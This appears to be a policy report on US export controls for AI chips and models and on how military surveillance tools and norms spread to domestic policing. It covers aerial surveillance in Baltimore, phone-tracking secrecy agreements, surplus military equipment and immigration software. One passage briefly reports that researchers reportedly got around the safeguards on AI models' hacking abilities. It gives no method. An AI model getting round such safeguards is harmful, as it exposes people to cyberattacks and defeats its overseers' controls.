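The bureau justifies these limits by citing military and intelligence uses of AI, such as cyber-espionage and weapons design. But the limits also apply to civilian customers, apart from an exemption for shopping and social media recommendations. An outsider can hardly tell whether a bank or an army is using a rented chip.

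An earlier regulation relies more heavily on that distinction. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions under which China could receive some advanced chips. It caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States. Controls on military users still apply, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that no banned organisation gets remote access. Much of the checking therefore falls to a company in China, where American officials have little power to inspect and the Chinese government can order it not to cooperate.

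For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department also restricted AI models themselves. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, even an employee working in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

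Lutnick's letter relied partly on a regulation against military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found a factual basis for concern about such users but no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreigner. It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counted as an export. An American customer with staff in Canada sued. Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" on June 26, and the department lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

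### Who kept access in June 2026

The pattern of access to Mythos does not suggest that export controls concentrated capability in shielded bodies. Two companies that people can sue, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to a preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 amid the separate dispute over Anthropic's supply chain label (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

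One episode of less than three weeks is weak evidence, but it is consistent with how the law works. Export controls distinguish American organisations from foreign ones. They give the US Army a lead over foreign hospitals and armies, but not over an American hospital, carmaker or AI company, which needs no export licence to use a chip at home.

The spread of small drones is also hard to reconcile with concentration in state hands. The number of non-state groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, according to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*. Such groups can often adapt commercial drones that are far too light for the MTCR to matter. AI models can be even harder to restrict. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce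 the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

The claim is more plausible for access that officials grant case by case. If Commerce had kept the June order and its list of trusted partners, the government could have given its own agencies and favoured contractors the best AI hacking tools months before anyone else could use them for defence.

### Whether licences make buyers answer for harm

Supporters of more exports argue that American sales bring American influence. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* describes carefully targeted sales of American missiles and drones as part of the solution to proliferation. CNAS (2017) attached more conditions, proposing that close allies could buy armed drones if they agreed to "principles for proper use". A buyer that breaks its promises could lose spare parts, training and future sales.

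American law provides some checks on arms exports. The president must normally notify Congress of a major arms sale 30 days in advance, or 15 for close allies, whereas the defence secretary can report a waiver for an American autonomous weapon after granting it. Congress has never blocked a sale by passing a resolution against it, but legislators have delayed some sales and forced changes to others. Once the weapons arrive, the State Department monitors commercial sales through its Blue Lantern programme, and the Pentagon monitors government sales through Golden Sentry. Officials may visit a base, compare serial numbers and check that nobody has passed the equipment to a third country.

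These visits are much better at detecting missing missiles than wrongful strikes. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2022 that Golden Sentry was not designed to verify how buyers use their equipment. That year GAO also examined American support for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates during their war in Yemen. The support was worth at least $54.6 billion from 2015 to 2021. The State Department and the Pentagon could not show GAO that they had investigated any possible misuse of American equipment.

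Washington has sometimes punished a buyer without such an investigation. In 2016 President Obama blocked a sale of guided bomb kits to Saudi Arabia after an air strike on a funeral in Yemen killed about 140 people. Trump approved the sale the next year. Biden suspended sales of offensive weapons in 2021 and resumed them in 2024. Saudi Arabia was accountable to the United States, but the penalty depended on who was president and how much Washington needed Saudi help.

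This is still more accountability than Yemeni civilians could have got from a Chinese sale. The difference shrinks if the United States relaxes its conditions to win customers, and *Air Force Times* noted that the 2025 change lacked clear principles on which drones to sell and to whom. Export conditions also apply only to the foreign buyer, so they don't restrict American strikes.

The licensing system has accountability problems of its own. The Commerce Department does not publish letters like the one it sent Anthropic, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) criticized this for leaving industry and the public unable to judge the threat. Congress has also started asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*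 (2026).

AI makes end-use checks harder because an inspector can count every chip in a data centre without learning whether the chips are used for film recommendations or military targeting. Suppliers could supervise use much more closely if the software ran on their own computers. They could record a foreign army's requests and cut off access after misuse, as Anthropic cut off everyone in June. But the Pentagon treated a similar power over the software it uses as a security risk, and foreign armies have the same reason to object. They could avoid this supervision by downloading an open model.

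## How military and intelligence practice reaches civilian life

Export controls govern who may buy a technology abroad, but a domestic police force can usually buy military technology without a licence, and some scholars argue that military habits arrive with it. The economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall call this the boomerang effect. In *Tyranny Comes Home* (Coyne and Hall, 2018), they argue that a government can test new ways of controlling people abroad because its constitution protects them much less. Soldiers and officials then bring those skills home, the equipment gets cheaper, and methods that once seemed extreme start to look normal.

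One of their examples is Ralph Van Deman, an American army officer who ran an intelligence office in the Philippines after 1898. His staff kept files on the finances, families and politics of leading Filipinos. Van Deman came home in 1902 and found the army had little interest in this work. In 1917, just after the United States entered the First World War, he got his own intelligence division. It worked with a volunteer group that carried out about three million investigations inside the country in little more than a year. Another is John Nelson, who had served in a Marine reconnaissance unit in Vietnam. He gave the Los Angeles police the idea for the first SWAT team, a heavily armed tactical squad, in 1967.

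Both men clearly brought ideas home, but each time a domestic emergency created the demand for them: a world war for Van Deman and the 1965 Watts riots for Nelson. Coyne and Hall accept that the effect can take decades and depends on what voters will tolerate. This makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any new police power in the United States follows some foreign war.

The spread of military and intelligence practice into civilian life is easier to trace by following one tool at a time and checking whether a norm came with it. A tool has spread when a police force uses it. The force may also adopt a norm, meaning a military or intelligence habit or legal rule, such as recording everyone in case one of them turns out to matter, or hiding a method from the courts. Police can get tools without norms through surplus equipment, shared contractors and staff who change jobs. Norms spread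 directly through court precedents and contract terms.

### From Iraq to Baltimore

*Angel Fire surveillance a key tactical asset* (Zachary, 2009), written for the US Air Force, describes a camera system that Marines used in Iraq. An aircraft circled over a city and continuously photographed a wide area. When a bomb exploded, analysts could rewind the pictures and trace whoever had planted it back to where they came from. Commanders also used the system to watch protests.

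Ross McNutt, the Air Force officer whose team built Angel Fire, later founded Persistent Surveillance Systems and sold a similar service to American police. His company flew over Baltimore in 2016 without the public's knowledge. The donors Laura and John Arnold helped pay for the flights, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *BPD's aerial surveillance program holds potential, needs study*, so the police did not have to ask the city for the money. Journalists revealed the flights that August, and the city stopped them after an outcry.

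The police tried again in 2020, this time with public meetings, a vote by a city board and outside evaluators. Arnold's foundation again offered to pay, and the initial request was about $3.7 million. *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (Fourth Circuit, 2021) describes how the system worked. The cameras took one image every second, each covering about 32 square miles. In good weather the planes could cover about 90% of the city for 12 hours a day. A person appeared as a single pixel, but analysts could follow that pixel until it passed a street camera or a licence plate reader.

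The results were modest. According to RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small...* (2021), the planes supplied evidence for only 10% of the crimes they were meant to help solve, partly because one of the three planned aircraft never flew. Among cases that police had not solved within a day, those with aerial evidence had a clearance rate 7 percentage points higher. That came to about 11 extra solved crimes in six months, or roughly $335,000 each if the city used the whole $3.7 million. RAND did not draw a conclusion about the programme's overall effect. Arnold's foundation also paid for the evaluation.

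The police had promised to keep the images for only 45 days. New York University's Policing Project found in its *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore’s Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Program* that the company kept everything indefinitely for the first three months. After that, it kept a whole day's images whenever the police asked about a crime from that day, which they did for most days. In one investigation, analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked her visitors.

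In June 2021 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled by eight votes to seven that the police needed a warrant to look at the data. The majority compared the system to putting an ankle monitor on everyone in the city. By then the pilot had already ended, in October 2020, and a new mayor who opposed the flights had let the contract end in February. The ruling still allowed the challengers to seek a ban on using the data the police had kept, and it made running a similar programme without warrants very risky for police in the five states the court covers.

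Both the camera and the practice of recording everyone came to Baltimore from Iraq. Neither lasted there, because journalists, voters, auditors and judges could act against them. Iraqis recorded by the same cameras had almost none of these protections.

### Phone trackers and secrecy agreements

A cell-site simulator imitates a mobile phone tower, so nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identification numbers. An operator can locate a particular phone by moving around with the device. The device also collects data from every other phone in range. Harris Corporation, a defence contractor that supplied the armed forces and intelligence agencies, made the best-known model, the Stingray. But the FBI was already using a similar device in 1995 to find the hacker Kevin Mitnick, so police did not simply inherit the technology from soldiers.

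The secrecy is better evidence of spillover. Before local police could buy the devices, they had to sign agreements with the FBI not to reveal anything about the technology, even in court. An agreement with the sheriff of Erie County, New York, let the FBI ask for a criminal case to be dropped to keep information about the device from coming out. The sheriff's office used its device at least 47 times between 2010 and 2014 and apparently sought a court order only once. In Florida, a man accused of armed robbery faced at least four years in prison. After a judge told the police to show his lawyers the device, prosecutors offered him six months' probation.

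The FBI's reason for the secrecy was that criminals would learn to avoid the devices, much as armies fear that enemies will learn to avoid their sensors. But criminal courts have to test evidence, and in April 2015 a Baltimore detective testified that the city's police had used the technology about 4,300 times since 2007. That September, the Justice Department began requiring its own agents to get warrants to use the devices in most cases. In 2016, in the case of Kerron Andrews, a Maryland appeals court held that police needed a warrant and strongly criticised the secrecy agreement.

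The norm of complete secrecy about the devices lasted for years in ordinary criminal cases before defence lawyers uncovered it, and agencies kept using the devices afterwards. A House committee reported in 2016 that the Justice and Homeland Security departments owned 434 and had spent about $95 million on them. In 2023 an inspector general found that the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not always obtained the court orders they needed.

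### Surplus equipment

Under the 1033 programme, the Pentagon gives police forces surplus equipment, from socks to armoured vehicles, and the forces pay only for shipping. The programme became controversial in 2014, after an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, killed Michael Brown, an unarmed teenager, and police met the protests with armoured vehicles and military rifles. Researchers then tried to find out what effects the equipment had.

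Bove and Gavrilova (2017), in *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier?*, used records of more than 176,000 transfers of surplus military equipment to 8,000 police agencies between 2006 and 2012. High crime might lead police to ask for more equipment, which would distort a simple comparison between counties. To avoid this, they used the fact that high military spending leaves the Pentagon with more surplus to give away. If the equipment reduces crime, crime should fall most after years of high spending in counties that often receive it. They estimated that 10% more equipment prevented 5.9 crimes per 100,000 people, or 0.24% of the average rate. For about $5,800 of extra equipment, a county avoided crimes that would have cost society around $112,000. They found no effect on arrests or on the number of suspects the police killed.

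Casey Delehanty and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion the same year, in a paper that Cole (2021) later submitted to Oregon's legislature. Their model, based on 390 yearly observations of counties in Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire, predicted 0.287 police killings a year in a county that had received no equipment and 0.656 in one that had received the maximum, an increase of 129%. Police who expect violence might order more equipment, so the researchers also counted the dogs that police killed, because departments don't order equipment based on how many dogs they expect to kill. Dog deaths also rose, but that result was only marginally significant.

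Both findings depended on faulty records. Ayse Eldes and Kenneth Lowande explain in Good Authority's *The Trump administration said that militarizing the police reduces crime* (2020) that the data released in 2014 listed only what each agency held that year, so a department that had returned ten rifles in 2010 would appear never to have had them. In later inventories, about one in five weapons and vehicles left their departments within five years.

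Anna Gunderson and colleagues at Emory University repeated the studies that linked military equipment for police to less crime, and at first got the same results. The effect disappeared when they used newer records for individual agencies, according to *Militarizing police does not reduce crime, new Emory data analysis finds* (2020). The older studies used county totals, so if crime fell in a city while a suburban force in the same county ordered armoured trucks, the trucks would seem to have reduced crime. LSU's *New Study Findings* (2020) adds that some counties had weapons in one release of the data and none in the other.

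Lowande's own study used 3.8 million inventory records and a natural experiment. In 2015 President Obama recalled some kinds of equipment, forcing several hundred departments to give it up. Lowande compared them with similar departments that lost nothing and found essentially no difference in violent crime or officer safety, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020). He also concluded that the bad data undermined the studies linking equipment to police violence.

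However, the recall covered only the categories Obama banned, such as grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles, which made up less than half a percent of the controlled equipment that police held, by the ACLU's count. Lowande's result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if police gave up their military rifles. Even ending the programme might not remove those rifles. The Policing Project's *Police Militarization*, for which researchers visited eight agencies, found that police also buy such equipment elsewhere and prefer to do so.

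The 1033 programme therefore spread a great deal of equipment, but the evidence does not show that the equipment made police behave like soldiers. The political effect of the research is clearer. In 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions cited the early studies on crime when the first Trump administration lifted Obama's limits. In April 2025 Trump ordered the defence secretary to work out how "military and national security assets" could help to prevent crime (Reason, 2025). Reason argues that such equipment makes officers act like occupying troops, a claim the re-analyses neither confirm nor rule out.

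### Drones, immigration software and data platforms

The origins of the newer AI tools are more mixed than the boomerang theory suggests.

| Tool | Use in the United States | Military or intelligence origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Small police drones | Fly to emergency calls ahead of officers | Mostly no |
| Predator drones | Watch the border and sometimes protests | Yes |
| Anduril's surveillance towers | Detect people crossing the border | No, the border came first |
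| Palantir's software for ICE | Combines records to find people for deportation | Partly |
| Mobile Fortify | Lets immigration officers identify faces by phone | Mostly no |
| Graphite spyware | Can break into phones | Yes |

Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018. Many police drones come from firms that first sold to hobbyists. Skydio's first drone followed its owner and filmed them skiing or cycling. The company won an Army contract in 2022 and stopped selling to consumers in 2023. The software that lets its drones avoid obstacles reached consumers before it reached soldiers and police.

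Customs and Border Protection adopted the military's Predator drone for surveillance, without its missiles. The agency has flown Predators since 2005, and used them over protests in Minneapolis in 2020 and Los Angeles in 2025. American police have killed with a remotely operated machine at least once, in Dallas in 2016, when officers used a bomb disposal robot to deliver an explosive to a man who had shot and killed five officers. Officers controlled the robot, so the case concerns remote force rather than autonomy. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots that way, but reversed the decision a week later after public protest.

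Palantir's history explains the "partly" in the table. Its founders adapted ideas from fraud detection at PayPal, a payments company, and a CIA-backed investment fund invested early in the firm. Intelligence analysts then helped shape the product. ICE has used Palantir's software since 2014, and in April 2025 it agreed to pay about $30 million for a new system, ImmigrationOS, to help choose people for deportation and track their departure. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which maps possible targets and scores how likely each address is to be current.

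Palantir supplies both ELITE and Maven, and both combine many records into a list of targets that a person acts on. Nobody has published evidence that ICE copied a military procedure. The similarity suggests it might have, but debt collectors score addresses too. A military supplier can also take on civilian work without bringing military practice with it. In 2023, England's National Health Service gave a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million to connect hospital data, and hospitals use the system for tasks such as scheduling operations.

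ICE's app Mobile Fortify resembles the handheld devices that American soldiers used to scan faces, irises and fingerprints in Iraq and Afghanistan, but it draws more directly on the face checks that the border agency runs at airports and on commercial software from the Japanese company NEC. The public learned of NEC's role from the list of AI uses that civilian agencies must publish. In the same list, ICE classed the app as high-impact and already deployed, although it had not finished the impact assessment that the budget office's rules require before deployment. A civilian agency had put a risky system into use too early, but outsiders could find this out, which they could not have done for a military targeting tool.

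Graphite has the clearest intelligence origin. Its maker is Paragon, an Israeli company whose founders include veterans of Unit 8200, the country's signals intelligence unit. The Biden administration suspended ICE's $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024 to check whether it complied with limits on commercial spyware, and ICE revived the contract in August 2025. Former intelligence staff and a shared contractor thus brought an intelligence method to an agency that enforces civil immigration law.

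In Xinjiang, China, police use a platform that gathers data on residents from checkpoints, cameras and phones and marks some of them for investigation. A state-owned military electronics company built it, and Human Rights Watch has linked its design to Chinese military doctrine on combining information from many sensors. Like Baltimore's planes, it records a whole population to find a few suspects, but no election or independent court could stop it. The Chinese government wanted that control from the start, so the transfer was deliberate. The case still suggests that how far a tool spreads depends more on accountability at home than on the tool's origin.

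### From civilian life to the armed forces

Much of the recent movement has been from civilian life to military use. Chatbots reached the public long before they reached most Pentagon staff or the secret networks. Clearview AI built its face recognition service from photographs on the internet and sold it mainly to American police. Ukraine's defence ministry began using it in March 2022 to identify dead soldiers and possible infiltrators. Ukraine's first-person-view drones derive from the ones hobbyists raced. Officials in Moscow have used the city's face recognition cameras to find men avoiding military service.

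Military money can also help create a technology that is first put into everyday use by a company that people can sue. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015. To speed up the work, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 the best entrant covered about 7 miles of a desert course of more than 140, but five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google hired engineers from the leading teams for the project that became Waymo. The Army missed its goal, while Waymo was carrying passengers by 2020.

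Armies have been more willing to adopt civilian products than to accept the restrictions their makers set. The Chinese drone maker DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in 2022 because it did not want its products used in combat, but both armies kept getting them through other sellers. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions on military use and lost its place as a supplier.

### Whether norms spread too

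The evidence that tools spread is much stronger than the evidence that norms do, but some military legal rules have reached civilian life. In *Carley v. Wheeled Coach* (1993), a federal appeals court ruled that the defence the Supreme Court gave military suppliers in *Boyle* could also protect a company that built an ambulance for the government, though another appeals court had limited the defence to military equipment. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), Muslims in California sued over an informant whom the FBI had sent into their mosques. The Supreme Court held that a 1978 surveillance law had not displaced the state secrets privilege, which came from a case about the crash of a military aircraft.

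Military practice may reach civilian agencies fastest through contract terms. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms for the Pentagon. Two months later, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed similar language for AI contracts. If civilian agencies adopt it, a supplier could not stop a welfare office from using its model in legal ways that the supplier considers unsafe. But civilian agencies face more legal limits than the Pentagon does, including privacy statutes and the budget office's rules on high-impact AI.

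*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* warned that weak military standards could lower civilian ones. This has not visibly happened with AI testing. When Trump withdrew the safeguards for national security AI in June 2026, the separate rules for civilian agencies stayed in force. A subtler danger is that officials could bring more police or immigration work under the weaker rules by describing it as national security, without changing the rules themselves.

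Intelligence agencies have both strengthened and weakened civilian standards. In the 1970s the National Security Agency helped protect a new public encryption standard against an attack that academics did not discover until years later. But it also pressed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every key. In 2014 the US standards agency withdrew its support for a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built in a weakness.

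Military engineering has raised civilian standards more often than the spillover claim implies. In 1949 the American military set out a procedure in which engineers list every way a part could fail and what would happen next. Carmakers adopted it in the 1970s, and it is now routine in industry. Similarly, in a DARPA contest that ended in August 2025, teams built AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. In the final round, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real, previously unknown ones. The teams agreed to release their tools to the public.

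Staff who move to civilian work can also bring careful habits. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's reactors. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. Many of its staff came from the Navy's reactor programme, which had trained its crews strictly because they lived beside the reactors. The plants' insurer later tied premiums to the institute's ratings, so companies that neglected the Navy's habits paid more for insurance.
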